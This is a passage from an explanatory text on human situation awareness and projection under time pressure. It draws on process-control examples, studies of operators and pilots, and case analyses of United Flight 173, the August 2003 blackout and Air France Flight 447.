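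Ecological interface design applies this idea to a whole system. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s for operators who face faults that designers did not foresee. The designer identifies the physical laws the system must obey, such as the conservation of mass and energy, and displays the relevant readings together so that operators can easily see when the readings conflict with those laws. For the vessel, the display could plot the change in level beside the total inflow minus the total outflow, including any measured leak. The level would show a gain of 5 m³ and the flows a loss of 8 m³, so the operator could see that the level was no longer a reliable measure of how much liquid the vessel held.

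In laboratory studies of a simulated system with two heated reservoirs, people using ecological displays diagnosed faults better than people who saw only the state of the components. Catherine Burns and colleagues (2008) then tested ecological displays with licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. The displays improved awareness in scenarios without a written procedure, mainly while operators were detecting the problem. In the other scenarios, they didn't consistently help and sometimes did worse on individual measures.

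These results support using ecological displays for unfamiliar faults, but not replacing every conventional display. The displays also depend on accurate sensors. If the leak in the vessel bypasses the flow meters, the calculated loss will be wrong, though a mismatch with the level may still alert the operator.

Another approach is to make a correct diagnosis less urgent. Since Three Mile Island, nuclear plants have used emergency procedures based on symptoms. Operators follow them to maintain essential functions, such as keeping the reactor's core covered with water, even if nobody knows what has failed. They can then work out the cause with less risk that a wrong guess will do damage.

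### A fresh view and a deliberate test

People who join a problem late may notice what the original crew has stopped questioning. David Woods (1984) studied 23 experienced nuclear crews in 99 simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their own errors in carrying out actions, but none of their errors in diagnosing the plant's state, which only people coming to the problem from outside noticed. The simulations did not isolate the effect of time pressure, but they are strong evidence that a crew shouldn't rely on correcting its own diagnosis.

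At Three Mile Island, too, a fresh view may have helped, although the evidence is less clear than accounts sometimes suggest. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the block valve, which finally stopped the leak. But Frederick also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

A newcomer is most useful before hearing the crew's diagnosis. If a colleague says, "The right engine failed, so check the landing plan," the newcomer will probably check the landing plan. Showing them the instruments and asking which engine has failed gives them a chance to disagree.

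When nobody else is available, the operator can test the diagnosis by asking what else could explain the readings and which observation would distinguish between the explanations. In Tschan's study, groups of doctors who reasoned explicitly were more likely to find the right diagnosis, but this is a correlation, and better doctors may simply have explained themselves more. A 2016 review by Kathryn Ann Lambe and colleagues found that guided reflection improved medical diagnosis most consistently, while results for other techniques were mixed. It is reasonable to expect some benefit in a cockpit or control room, but these studies don't show how large it would be under severe time pressure.

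Whether to make such a test depends on how long it takes. If a check reliably catches a wrong diagnosis, it saves time on average when

chance of being wrong × time lost by being wrong > time the check takes.

Suppose an operator has a 20% chance of being wrong, a wrong response would waste 100 seconds, and a check takes 15 seconds. The check is worth making because it saves 20 seconds on average (0.2 × 100). If the chance of being wrong is 10%, the check saves only 10 seconds on average, which is less than it takes. If being wrong could destroy the aircraft, even a small chance of error justifies a check, provided there is time to finish it.

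An overconfident operator will underestimate the chance of error, but a fixed rule avoids this problem. Many airlines now require both pilots to confirm which engine has failed before either shuts it down, however certain they are.

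## Projection and how it fails under time pressure

A crew that has correctly identified a failed engine still has to work out how far the aircraft can fly without it. To do that, the crew must project future values from the current readings.

### Running a mental model forward

People project by mental simulation. They start from the present values, use their mental model to work out the values a little later, and repeat the step from there. When the flows are steady, the tank operator can skip most of this and divide the remaining space by the net inflow to get the time to overflow. When the flows are changing, the operator has to work minute by minute while remembering the tank's contents, both flows, how they are changing, and which minute the simulation has reached.

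To consider an action, such as half-closing the inlet valve, the operator has to run the mental simulation again and remember the earlier result for comparison. If each simulated minute takes five seconds, looking ten minutes ahead takes 50 seconds, and doing so for three possible actions takes two and a half minutes. A phone call halfway through can make the operator forget the running figures.

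Mary Hegarty (1992) showed participants diagrams of pulley systems and asked whether a given part would move in a given way when someone pulled the rope. They took longer over parts further along the causal chain, which suggests that people work out the movement one part at a time. Gary Klein collected many cases of mental simulation by experts and found that the simulations rarely involved more than about three changing factors or six steps. Predicting what a chemical plant or a power grid will do can easily require more.

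Skilled people partly avoid this limit by projecting early. René Amalberti and François Deblon (1992) studied French fighter pilots on fast, low-level missions and found that experienced pilots spent much of their spare time anticipating problems. A pilot who has already decided what to do if low on fuel at a certain point on the route only has to recognise the situation when it arises.

A hurried person can easily skip projection because nothing reminds them to do it, whereas an alarm keeps sounding and a controller repeats an unanswered call. Projection is therefore likely to suffer under time pressure, though perception suffered more in Tan and Zhang's experiment with drivers.

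### A poor model and an accelerating tank

A person may also project carefully from a poor mental model. Suppose that a second feed pump starts automatically when the original tank reaches 80 m³, adding 3 m³ a minute. The tank reaches 80 m³ after five minutes, and the remaining 20 m³ fills in another four minutes at the new rate of 5 m³ a minute. An operator who doesn't know about the second pump will expect the tank to overflow after 15 minutes instead of nine.

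Even an operator who knows the equipment can go wrong by extending a trend too far. Suppose there is no second pump, but a filter is slowly clogging, so that the outflow falls by 0.2 m³ a minute every minute. The contents now rise by 2 m³ a minute at first, 2.2 after one minute and 2.4 after two. After *t* minutes, the tank has gained 2t + 0.1t², so it overflows when

2t + 0.1t² = 30,

which gives t = 10. An operator who extends the present rise of 2 m³ a minute still expects to have 15 minutes.

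| Minutes from now | Outflow (m³ a minute) | Actual contents (m³) | Contents if the present trend continued (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 72.1 | 72 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 82.5 | 80 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 100 | 90 |

The operator has 10 minutes but believes there are 15. Closing the inlet valve takes nine minutes, so the operator must start within one minute but believes there are six to spare. If finding the cause takes four minutes, the whole job needs 13. The operator then feels no time pressure, because the ratio of time required to time available seems to be 0.87 (13 ÷ 15), but the actual ratio is 1.3 (13 ÷ 10) and the pressure is severe.

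The operator gets almost no warning from the contents during that first minute, because the gauge reads 72.1 m³ instead of the expected 72. If the operator looked again after five minutes, they would see 82.5 m³ rising at 3 m³ a minute and expect an overflow in 5.8 minutes, close to the true figure of five. But they would have needed to start for the valve four minutes earlier to reach it in time.

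People find such problems hard even without a deadline. Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman (2000) gave business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology graphs of the flows into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the amount of water in it. The students scored 77% on average when the inflow jumped between constant values, but 48% when it rose and fell steadily, which makes the amount of water follow a curve, as in the accelerating tank.

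People's projections are less accurate when acceleration is faster. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. At that rate of growth, it would reach about 22,000 five years later, but most people's estimates were far too low. Neither experiment tested time pressure, but it is unlikely to help people avoid a mistake they make even with time to think.

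### Effects that arrive late

Projection has to include the results of actions already taken. Suppose the original tank is gaining 2 m³ a minute, and the operator opens a drain enough to remove 2 m³ a minute. The drain takes three minutes to respond. Seeing no change after one minute, the operator opens it by the same amount again, and then again a minute later. The level steadies at three minutes, and the operator may think the problem is solved. By five minutes, the drain is removing 6 m³ a minute and the tank is losing 4 m³ a minute.

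Waiting would have avoided this, but that is hard for an operator who feels short of time. It means trusting a forecast that the first adjustment will work while every instrument suggests that it hasn't.

Sterman (1989) studied a similar mistake with a game in which teams of four ran a beer supply chain. Each player managed one stage, from factory to shop, and paid for holding stock and for running out. Orders took several weeks of game time to arrive. Customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and then stayed constant. Across 11 teams, costs averaged about ten times what they would have been under a good ordering rule. Players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not received, so they ordered it again.

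Berndt Brehmer and Robert Allard (1991) tested the effects of delay in an urgent task, in which people directed units fighting a simulated forest fire. Participants did worse when reports from the units arrived late. Someone who receives a late report has to project twice, first from the moment the report describes to the present, and then from the present to the time when new orders will take effect.

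### Continuing a plan after conditions change

A plan contains a projection, because it assumes certain future conditions. A pilot who sets off for an airport expects to be able to land there. Plan continuation means keeping to the original plan despite signs that it should change.

Judith Orasanu, Lynne Martin and Jeannie Davison (1998) examined tactical decision errors that the NTSB had identified in airline accidents, and classified about three-quarters as plan continuation errors. They suggested that crews underestimate the risk when conditions are ambiguous and worsen gradually. Time pressure could add to the problem because diverting requires a new route, fuel calculation and approach, while a crew that continues can use the projection it already has.

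One explanation for why pilots fly on into bad weather is that they become more committed to a flight as they invest time in it. Douglas Wiegmann, Juliana Goh and David O'Hare (2002) tested this in a simulator. Pilots flying by sight met worsening weather either early or late in a cross-country flight, and the researchers measured how far they flew into it before turning away. The early group flew further and made more optimistic estimates of the conditions, the opposite of what we would expect if commitment were the cause. More experienced pilots turned away sooner. The results suggest that pilots continue more because they misjudge the weather than because they are reluctant to waste the journey.

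Real flights provide more direct evidence about time pressure. Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak (1999) compared radar records of thunderstorms near Dallas–Fort Worth airport with the tracks of arriving aircraft. In nearly 2,000 encounters, pilots flew into the storm about two-thirds of the time. They did so more often when near the airport or more than 15 minutes late. Unlike a set of accidents, this study includes the pilots who turned away. But it can't show what any of the pilots projected, and some who flew in may have foreseen the risk and accepted it.

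### United Airlines Flight 173

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a thump and the cockpit lights did not show that all of it was locked. The crew circled near the airport at 5,000 feet for about an hour while they checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers. The aircraft then ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 of the 189 people on board.

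The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), reprinted in AVweb's *Close-Up*, includes the crew's conversations about fuel. The aircraft began circling at about 17:12 with about 13,334 lb of fuel and burned about 220 lb a minute, so it had enough for about 61 minutes. The crew could have divided the remaining fuel by the burn rate every time someone mentioned the fuel.

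| Time | Fuel mentioned | Time left at 220 lb a minute | Fuel would run out at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:41 | 7,000 lb | 32 min | 18:13 |
| 17:49 | 5,000 lb | 23 min | 18:12 |
| 17:57 | 4,000 lb | 18 min | 18:15 |
| 18:02 | 3,000 lb | 14 min | 18:16 |

All four figures give nearly the same time, which is about when the last engines failed. But the NTSB found no evidence that anyone related fuel to time during the final half hour.

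The captain made a forecast of a kind at 17:50, when he asked for landing figures that assumed another 15 minutes of flight and 3,000 to 4,000 lb of fuel remaining. But 15 minutes would use 3,300 lb, leaving at most 1,700 of the 5,000 lb he had just read out. The flight engineer warned that 15 minutes would "really run us low on fuel here", but did not say when the fuel would run out. A minute later, the captain had him tell the airline that they would land with about 4,000 lb.

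The captain had agreed to land at about 18:05 but had said he would not hurry the flight attendants, and he gave them no time limit. At 18:01, the aircraft was about five nautical miles from the airport when the first officer accepted a turn away from it. At 18:06, when they were 17 miles away, the captain decided to land. An engine began to fail almost immediately, and when the first officer told him, the captain asked why.

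At 18:12:42 the aircraft still had 12 miles to go. It had covered the previous six miles in just under two minutes, so it needed about four more minutes. Thirty-nine seconds later, the flight engineer reported that two engines had failed.

The crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, also distracted by landing gear, had not noticed that they were descending. The United crew had the fuel figures and discussed them, so they failed mainly at projection. They also showed plan continuation, since they kept preparing for a gear collapse after the lack of fuel had become the greater danger.

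Perception may also have failed, in two ways. The NTSB thought the crew's instrument scan had probably narrowed as they concentrated on the gear. The new fuel gauges also showed three digits that the crew had to multiply by 100 for each tank or by 1,000 for the total. The captain and flight engineer may have confused the two multipliers near the end, though the NTSB found no sign of this earlier. The NTSB also concluded that the first officer and flight engineer either had not fully understood how critical the fuel was, a failure of comprehension, or had not conveyed their concern to the captain.

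### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio blacked out an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. Grid operators use software for some of their projection. Starting from the current state of the grid, contingency analysis simulates losing lines and generators one at a time, calculates where the power would flow instead, and identifies any overloads. Operators are supposed to keep the grid able to withstand the loss of any one line or generator, and after a loss they have 30 minutes to restore that margin.

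The analysis depends on a second program, the state estimator, which works out the grid's present condition from incomplete measurements. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the regional coordinator, MISO, effectively lost both programs from 12:15 to 16:04. A line outage missing from the data caused the first failure. An analyst corrected the problem but forgot to turn automatic running back on before going to lunch. By the time someone noticed, a second line had gone out of service, and MISO's program still treated it as working.

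FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio, had its own contingency analysis, but nobody there consulted it that afternoon. At 15:05 one of FirstEnergy's main lines touched an overgrown tree and shut down. From then on, the loss of one more line could push others past their emergency limits.

A second line hit a tree 26 minutes later, before the 30 minutes allowed for recovery had passed. The load on a third line jumped from an estimated 82% to 120% of its normal rating, and that line failed within ten minutes, also after touching a tree. Smaller lines then failed one after another. At 16:05:57 an overloaded fourth line shut down, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

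After the first line failed, contingency analysis could have shown FirstEnergy what losing another would do, which would have given it a reason to act before a second one failed. The analysis could not have predicted which line would touch a tree, and the first to fail was carrying only 44% of its rated load.

A forecast based on an incorrect picture of the system was not much help. At 15:35 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, foresaw that the third line might overload and asked for a 350 MW reduction in power transfers, not knowing that the second line had already failed. Such reductions usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, and the third line failed six minutes later. The Task Force calculated that the reduction would have done little anyway.

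Disconnecting customers would have been quicker, and the Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand this way around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. The necessary cut grew rapidly as lines failed, so each delay made the decision more drastic.

FirstEnergy's operators also lacked much of Level 1 awareness. Their alarm software had stopped at about 14:14 without their knowing, so they took the lack of alarms to mean all was well. This mistake led to errors at Level 2. When American Electric Power phoned at 14:32 to ask about a line that had briefly shut down, the operators dismissed the information because their own system had shown nothing. They did not begin to recognise their situation until about 15:45, so for most of the afternoon they felt no urgency even though they had little time.

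*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry body that set reliability standards, attributed the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations rather than to the alarm software. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its power lines and had given its operators no backup way to monitor the grid. Better projection in the control room would have had to make up for both failures.

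### Predictor displays and time remaining

A trend display shows how a value has changed, so the operator can see its direction and speed. A predictor display also calculates future values. For the tank that is filling at an increasing rate, a trend line would curve upwards, while a predictor that allowed for the falling outflow could show that the tank will overflow in ten minutes. The operator would no longer have to keep the intermediate steps of the projection in working memory.

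Shanqing Yin, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2015) tested predictors with 50 people who had no professional experience of process control. Each ran a simulated mixing plant with either no predictor or one of four that differed in precision. More precise predictors generally helped more, but one of intermediate precision gave the best results overall. The experiment supports giving beginners predictors for routine control, but doesn't show how much experts would benefit in an emergency.

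A predictor can also mislead people if its model or data are wrong. A tank predictor that assumed a constant outflow would show 15 minutes, and its neat figure might discourage the operator from checking. When the data in MISO's software did not match the grid, the software failed to produce an acceptable answer, which at least showed that something was wrong. An attractive predictor can hold too much attention, as the highway-in-the-sky display did.

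Showing the time remaining is simpler. On Flight 173, a display reading "23 minutes" at 17:49 would have given the crew the figure they did not work out by dividing the remaining fuel by the burn rate. The display should also show the uncertainty in that figure. According to an analysis that United prepared for the NTSB, the total fuel gauge could probably read as much as 1,239 lb too high when the tanks were nearly empty, which is almost six minutes of flight at 220 lb a minute.

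### Deadlines set in advance

A crew can also project once, while there is time, and use the result to set a deadline. The NTSB said the crew of Flight 173 should have set a time for starting the approach, allowing for possible gauge errors and a second attempt at landing. When they began circling, they had 61 minutes of fuel. If they had reserved 10 minutes for the approach, 15 for a second attempt and 6 for gauge error, they would have had 30 minutes left and would have needed to start the approach by 17:42. The NTSB thought they could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the gear problem.

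After setting the deadline, the crew would only have had to watch the clock and recalculate if the rate of fuel use changed. One of them could have said "It's 17:42, we have to go in," which is harder to overlook than a remark about fuel being low.

People don't always respect such limits. Airlines generally require pilots to abandon an approach if the aircraft is not at a suitable speed, height and configuration by a set point. The Flight Safety Foundation found that crews abandon only about 3% of the approaches that break these rules. Most of the others end safely, which may teach pilots that the limit doesn't matter. A limit is more likely to work if the crew agree beforehand who will announce that it has been reached and what they will do next.

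### Why error counts contain so few failures of projection

Only 6% of the awareness errors in Endsley's accident study were at Level 3 (projection). Yet experts appear to rely heavily on projection, and Wickens singled it out in 2015 as important and difficult. Accident data may understate its importance partly because good projection prevents emergencies. If a pilot sees early that fuel will be short and lands elsewhere, there is no accident to investigate and probably no incident to report.

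The level assigned to an error can also depend on how the error is described. The NTSB's statement of the probable cause of Flight 173 begins with the captain's failure to monitor the fuel properly, which an analyst could count as Level 1. In the same statement, the NTSB said that the other two crew members may not have fully understood how critical the fuel state was, which sounds like Level 2. In its detailed findings, it said that the crew failed to relate the fuel to time and distance, which is Level 3. An analyst who allowed only one error per accident could justify choosing any of the three levels.

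A missing forecast also rarely leaves evidence. Flight 173 is an exception because the crew often talked about fuel but never said when it would run out. Investigators could look for similar gaps elsewhere by noting each time a crew mentioned a quantity that was running low and whether anyone said when it would run out. If nobody did, someone might still have done the calculation, but the rest of the crew had no chance to use or correct it.

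## How a failure at one level spreads and how awareness is regained

A failure at one level tends to cause failures at the others, which is partly why an analyst could place the error on Flight 173 at any of the three levels.

### One misread figure

The operator who misreads the original tank's inflow has failed at perception. The misreading leads them to believe the level is steady when the contents are at 70 m³ and rising by 2 m³ a minute, which is a failure of comprehension. They then fail at projection, because they expect no trouble from this tank and turn to other work.

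The mistaken belief also delays its own correction. An operator who suspected a rise would look again after a minute, see 72 m³ and still have 14 minutes. An operator who believes the level is steady looks again only when an alarm sounds at 90 m³, ten minutes after the mistake. Five minutes remain and closing the inlet valve takes nine, so the ratio of time required to time available is 1.8. If the operator then spends two minutes working out why the tank is nearly full, the ratio rises to 3 (9 ÷ 3).

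A failure can also start with comprehension. An operator who mistakenly diagnoses a blocked filter will watch the filter and may miss the puddle under a cracked pipe. Corrections can spread in the same way, because an operator who suspects a crack knows to look for a puddle. Endsley's model allows perception and comprehension to influence each other.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders 23 months later, and the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012.

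The captain had gone to rest. The co-pilot in the right seat was flying, and the more experienced co-pilot in the left seat was monitoring. Ice crystals then blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual automatic stall protection.

A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

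The table gives the time left before impact in brackets. The last column is inference, mostly the BEA's, because the pilots rarely said what they thought was happening.

| Time | Information available | What the crew said and did | What they may have believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 (4 min 23 s) | An alarm signals that the autopilot has disconnected; the aircraft rolls right; the displayed altitude falls by about 300 feet | The flying pilot says "I have the controls" and moves the stick left and back; two brief stall warnings follow | Something is wrong, and they may need to regain altitude |
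| 02:10:16 (4 min 12 s) | Displayed speeds have collapsed; messages list the effects of the fault but not its cause | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and reads out messages in a disorganised way | The speeds are unreliable, perhaps as part of a more complex failure |
| About 02:10:30 (4 min) | The altimeters show a climb | The monitoring pilot tells his colleague several times to descend; the nose comes down, but not enough | The climb is being corrected |
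| 02:10:36 (3 min 52 s) | The left display shows the correct speed again, 223 knots | The monitoring pilot changes the source of his colleague's data, then calls the captain | The displays still can't be trusted |
| 02:10:51 (3 min 37 s) | The stall warning starts again, and the aircraft soon begins to shake | The flying pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose; neither pilot mentions the warning | Unclear |
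| About 02:11:06 (3 min 22 s) | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots; the aircraft is near its highest point, about 38,000 feet | The flying pilot keeps raising the nose | The displays still can't be trusted |
| 02:11:42 (2 min 46 s) | The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute; the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops | The captain returns; the co-pilots tell him they have lost control and "tried everything" | They don't understand what is happening |
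| 02:12:02 (2 min 26 s) | The angle of attack is about 40 degrees | The flying pilot says "I have no more displays"; about 15 seconds later he lowers the nose, and the stall warning returns | Lowering the nose may have made things worse |
| 02:13:32 (56 s) | The aircraft is approaching 10,000 feet | The flying pilot mentions the altitude and soon hands over the controls | They are running out of height, for reasons they don't understand |
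| 02:14:17 (11 s) | Automatic warnings tell the crew they are sinking and must pull up | The recordings stop at 02:14:28 | Unknown |

The aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly normally less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA concluded that by about 02:12, only an extremely purposeful crew who understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered. The crew therefore had less than two minutes in which they could realistically have saved the aircraft, which is shorter than the time to impact.

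The original fault was even shorter, with the left speed display wrong for 29 seconds and the right for at most 61. The right display stayed wrong for longer partly because the monitoring pilot changed its source. By the time the speeds agreed again, the pilots had good reason to distrust them.

### How the error spread

The monitoring pilot did not notice the start of the climb, probably because he was trying to identify the fault. He then attended to the flight path for about 12 seconds. When the nose came down a little, he seems to have thought his colleague would finish the correction, and he returned to the fault while the aircraft was still climbing.

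Neither pilot appears to have projected where the climb would lead. At that height, an airliner can climb steeply only by giving up speed. If thrust just balances drag, the speed after a climb of *h* metres is

speed after = √(speed before² − 2 × 9.8 × h).

An aircraft that starts at 240 metres a second and climbs 3,000 feet (914 metres) slows to about 199, a loss of 17%. Flight 447 lost more, partly because drag grew as the angle of attack increased. No pilot would do this calculation in an emergency, but one who knew that climbing reduces speed could expect trouble even without a working speed display. The BEA thought that a better understanding of high-altitude flight could have helped the crew to anticipate the danger and descend.

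Without that projection, the stall warning came as a surprise. The monitoring pilot had begun calling the captain two seconds before the warning started, and waiting for the captain took up much of his attention. Over the next minute, he also checked that the wings were level and the engines had enough thrust, but the angle of the nose mattered most.

### Why nobody recognised the stall

The second stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA offered several explanations for the crew's failure to respond correctly but did not settle on one.

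The pilots may not have noticed the warning, which would be a failure of perception. Another alert, for leaving the selected altitude, had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. Pilots in Dehais's simulated windshear missed an alarm while struggling to fly. But the flying pilot applied full thrust when the warning started, which suggests he heard it. He had reduced thrust four seconds earlier, so he may have thought the reduction had set off the warning and that he only needed to undo it.

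The pilots may instead have heard the warning and dismissed it. They had already heard two brief warnings that seemed to mean nothing, and no display confirmed that a stall was near. Many pilots believed this type of aircraft could not stall, which was reasonable only while the automatic protection was working. The monitoring pilot had read out the change of mode, but his colleague may not have understood what it meant. The BEA studied other flights that had lost their airspeed readings and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant.

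A third explanation is that the flying pilot thought the aircraft was going too fast. He could hear rushing air and feel shaking, which he had been trained to associate with excessive speed as well as with a stall. Fifty-one seconds after the warning began, he said, "I have the impression we have speed." He then reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. This explanation fits these later actions better than his earlier use of full thrust.

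He may also have recognised the danger of a stall but wrongly used a remedy suited to low altitude. The procedure for a stall warning just after take-off called for full thrust with the nose about 12.5 degrees up. The display bars that suggest where to point the nose had reappeared, and they may have seemed to confirm that figure.

These explanations may apply to different pilots or different moments. The flying pilot sometimes responded as if the aircraft was too slow and sometimes as if it was too fast, which fits someone who never settled on an explanation. He did not say what he thought, so the recordings can't resolve the question.

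The warning's design later made recovery harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the flying pilot seems to have reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it.

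This can't explain why the crew missed the stall at first, because the warning was continuous then. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, and that pilots practise recovering from stalls at high altitude. The display would help most if the crew doubted the warning, while practice would help most if they understood it but chose the wrong response.

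### What regaining awareness requires

To regain awareness, people have to notice that their picture of the situation is wrong, stabilise the system, read the basic facts again and rebuild their explanation. The crew at Kegworth never noticed their mistake, because their explanation seemed to fit. The crew of Flight 447 quickly noticed that they did not understand what was happening, but could not complete the other steps.

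Stabilising the system gives people more time for the rest of the recovery. The tank operator who discovers the mistake at 90 m³ has five minutes for a nine-minute job. If they can immediately open a drain that removes 1 m³ a minute, the net gain falls from 2 m³ to 1 m³ a minute and the remaining time doubles to ten minutes. The ratio of time required to time available falls from 1.8 to 0.9, even though the operator still doesn't know what went wrong.

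The procedure for unreliable airspeed works similarly. The pilots turn off the automatic systems that depend on airspeed and, where necessary, set a known nose angle and engine thrust. The aircraft then flies at a safe speed whether or not the crew can read it. Neither pilot on Flight 447 called for this procedure. They may not have recognised the fault, because in their simulator training a few months earlier it had appeared without the long list of messages they now faced.

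Rereading the basic facts means looking at them without assuming the current explanation is right. Soon after the captain returned, the nose was up, the engines were near full power and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Together, these facts pointed strongly to a stall, and none required an airspeed reading.

The captain could have provided a fresh view, but he had missed the events that led to the descent, and the stall warning stopped soon after he arrived. He would have needed to question the co-pilots, but the urgency left little opportunity. A newcomer needs some time and reliable information, so it helps to call one early.

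### Startle, surprise and interruption

Startle is a rapid stress reaction to something sudden or threatening, such as a loud bang, while surprise is a reaction to information that conflicts with what a person expected. A pilot who sees the fuel falling too slowly may be surprised without being startled. Chen (2026) describes earlier research suggesting that the stress of being startled interferes with thinking, whereas surprise takes up mental capacity because the person has to make sense of what happened.

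Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had airline pilots recover from a simulated stall, once when they expected it and once when it surprised them. The pilots performed worse when surprised. A pilot who practises only announced stalls may therefore seem better prepared than they are.

In a simulator experiment, Landman (2018) measured how long 20 airline pilots took to name a fault that surprised them. The pilots were in two groups of ten that had practised differently.

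| Fault | Average time to name it, by group | Pilots who named it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One engine slowly loses power | 22 s and 21 s | 17 of 20 |
| The rudder loses most of its effect | 11 s and 24 s | 12 of 20 |
| The displayed speed drifts away from the true speed | 118 s and 136 s | 18 of 20 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The times include the period when a fault was still too small to notice, because the engine took 20 seconds to lose power and the speed error grew by only one knot a second. They leave out pilots who never named the fault, so the average pilot would have needed longer.

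Naming a fault is only part of regaining awareness. After 11 seconds, the monitoring pilot on Flight 447 said that they had lost their speed readings, but the crew never understood what followed.

An interruption can also damage good awareness. People who are interrupted may lose their place, as they did in Altmann's experiment, and miss changes in the situation while they are away. Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz (2007) recorded the computer use of 27 office workers. When an alert drew the workers away from a task, they spent about 10 minutes on the interruption and another 10 to 15 minutes before returning to focused work on the task. These times include other things they chose to do, so a crew in an emergency could return much faster. The captain at Kegworth, however, never resumed his review after air traffic control interrupted it.

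### Training for surprise

Landman also tested whether less predictable practice prepares pilots for surprises. All 20 pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. One group knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times. The other group practised failures in a mixed order, with varied wind and timing, and at first knew only that something would go wrong.

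Every pilot then faced an unannounced engine failure followed by a rudder failure. Nine of the ten who had trained unpredictably landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had trained predictably. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. The unpredictable group used less engine power at low speed, which kept the aircraft controllable. They also found the events easier to understand.

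The difference is large even for such a small experiment. But when the surprise was a false speed reading, which neither group had practised, the groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified it, how surprised they were or how well they felt they understood it. The training seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, but there is no evidence that it helped them handle surprises in general. The pilots also practised for about 30 minutes and were tested soon afterwards, so the benefit may not last.

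### A procedure for regaining awareness

Another approach is to teach pilots a routine to use after any surprise. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested one called COOL. The pilot calms down by breathing deeply and relaxing, observes by calling out the basic instrument readings, outlines what the problem might be, and leads by making a plan and carrying it out.

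Twelve airline pilots learned the routine and another twelve practised without it. Each then flew four scenarios alone in a simulator, including one in which cargo broke loose and forced the nose up. The researchers scored the pilots against a list of appropriate actions and correct diagnoses.

| Part of the task | Average score with COOL | Average score without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
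| Diagnosis | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The routine did not improve diagnosis or significantly reduce pilots' anxiety. But pilots who used it made better decisions, such as flying higher to leave more room for error, perhaps because they had thought about what the aircraft might do next.

The poorer immediate control is a serious drawback. The researchers had told the pilots to fly the aircraft first, but in the cargo scenario, five of the eight pilots with usable recordings began calling out readings before they had recovered. These pilots may have been unusually keen to use a routine they had just learned. Landman and colleagues suggest adding a first step, such as "Fly", to put stabilising the aircraft ahead of working out what had happened.

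Pilots' approval of a routine is weak evidence that it works. Forty KLM pilots trained in a similar technique in a project for EASA, the European aviation safety agency. Landman and colleagues report that the pilots rated it 8.3 out of 10 on average and called out more observations. However, the pilots' task was to carry out the technique properly, so the results don't show whether it improved their decisions.

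### Intensive-care teams

Hospital teams face similar problems when a patient suddenly gets worse. Jonsson, Brulin and colleagues (2021), in *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, randomly assigned intensive-care staff in Sweden to simulation training with or without teaching about situation awareness. The teaching took two hours, half online and half in a group discussion, and the staff also discussed situation awareness after their first simulated patient. The researchers compared how much 11 teams with the teaching and nine without it improved from the first patient to the second.

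The teaching had no statistically significant effect on awareness. Average SAGAT scores rose from 45% to 55% in the teams that received it and from 48% to 49% in the others (p = 0.062). The teaching also had no significant effect on how thoroughly teams followed a standard treatment checklist (p = 0.49).

Observers who did not know which teams had received the teaching did see leadership improve more in those teams. On a scale from 0 to 4, it rose from 2.67 to 3.17 with the teaching and from 2.50 to 2.59 without it (p = 0.003). Task management also improved more, but teamwork and the overall rating did not. None of the differences between the groups was significant when the researchers measured the change from an earlier session, months before the teaching.

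The study made 13 such comparisons, which increases the risk of a false positive. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004 (0.05 ÷ 13). The result for leadership would pass, but the one for task management (p = 0.018) would not.

The teaching may have made teams better organised without increasing what they knew about the patient. Or it may have improved awareness by too little to detect with 20 teams. The researchers had calculated that they needed 22 teams to detect a one-point rise on the four-point performance scale, so the study could easily have missed a smaller but useful effect.

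## Objections to the model and to "loss of situation awareness" as a cause

Critics have argued since the 1990s that when investigators attribute a crash to the crew's "loss of situation awareness", they are usually describing the crash in other words rather than explaining it. Some critics object only to this use of the phrase, while others object to the three-level model itself.

### The circularity argument

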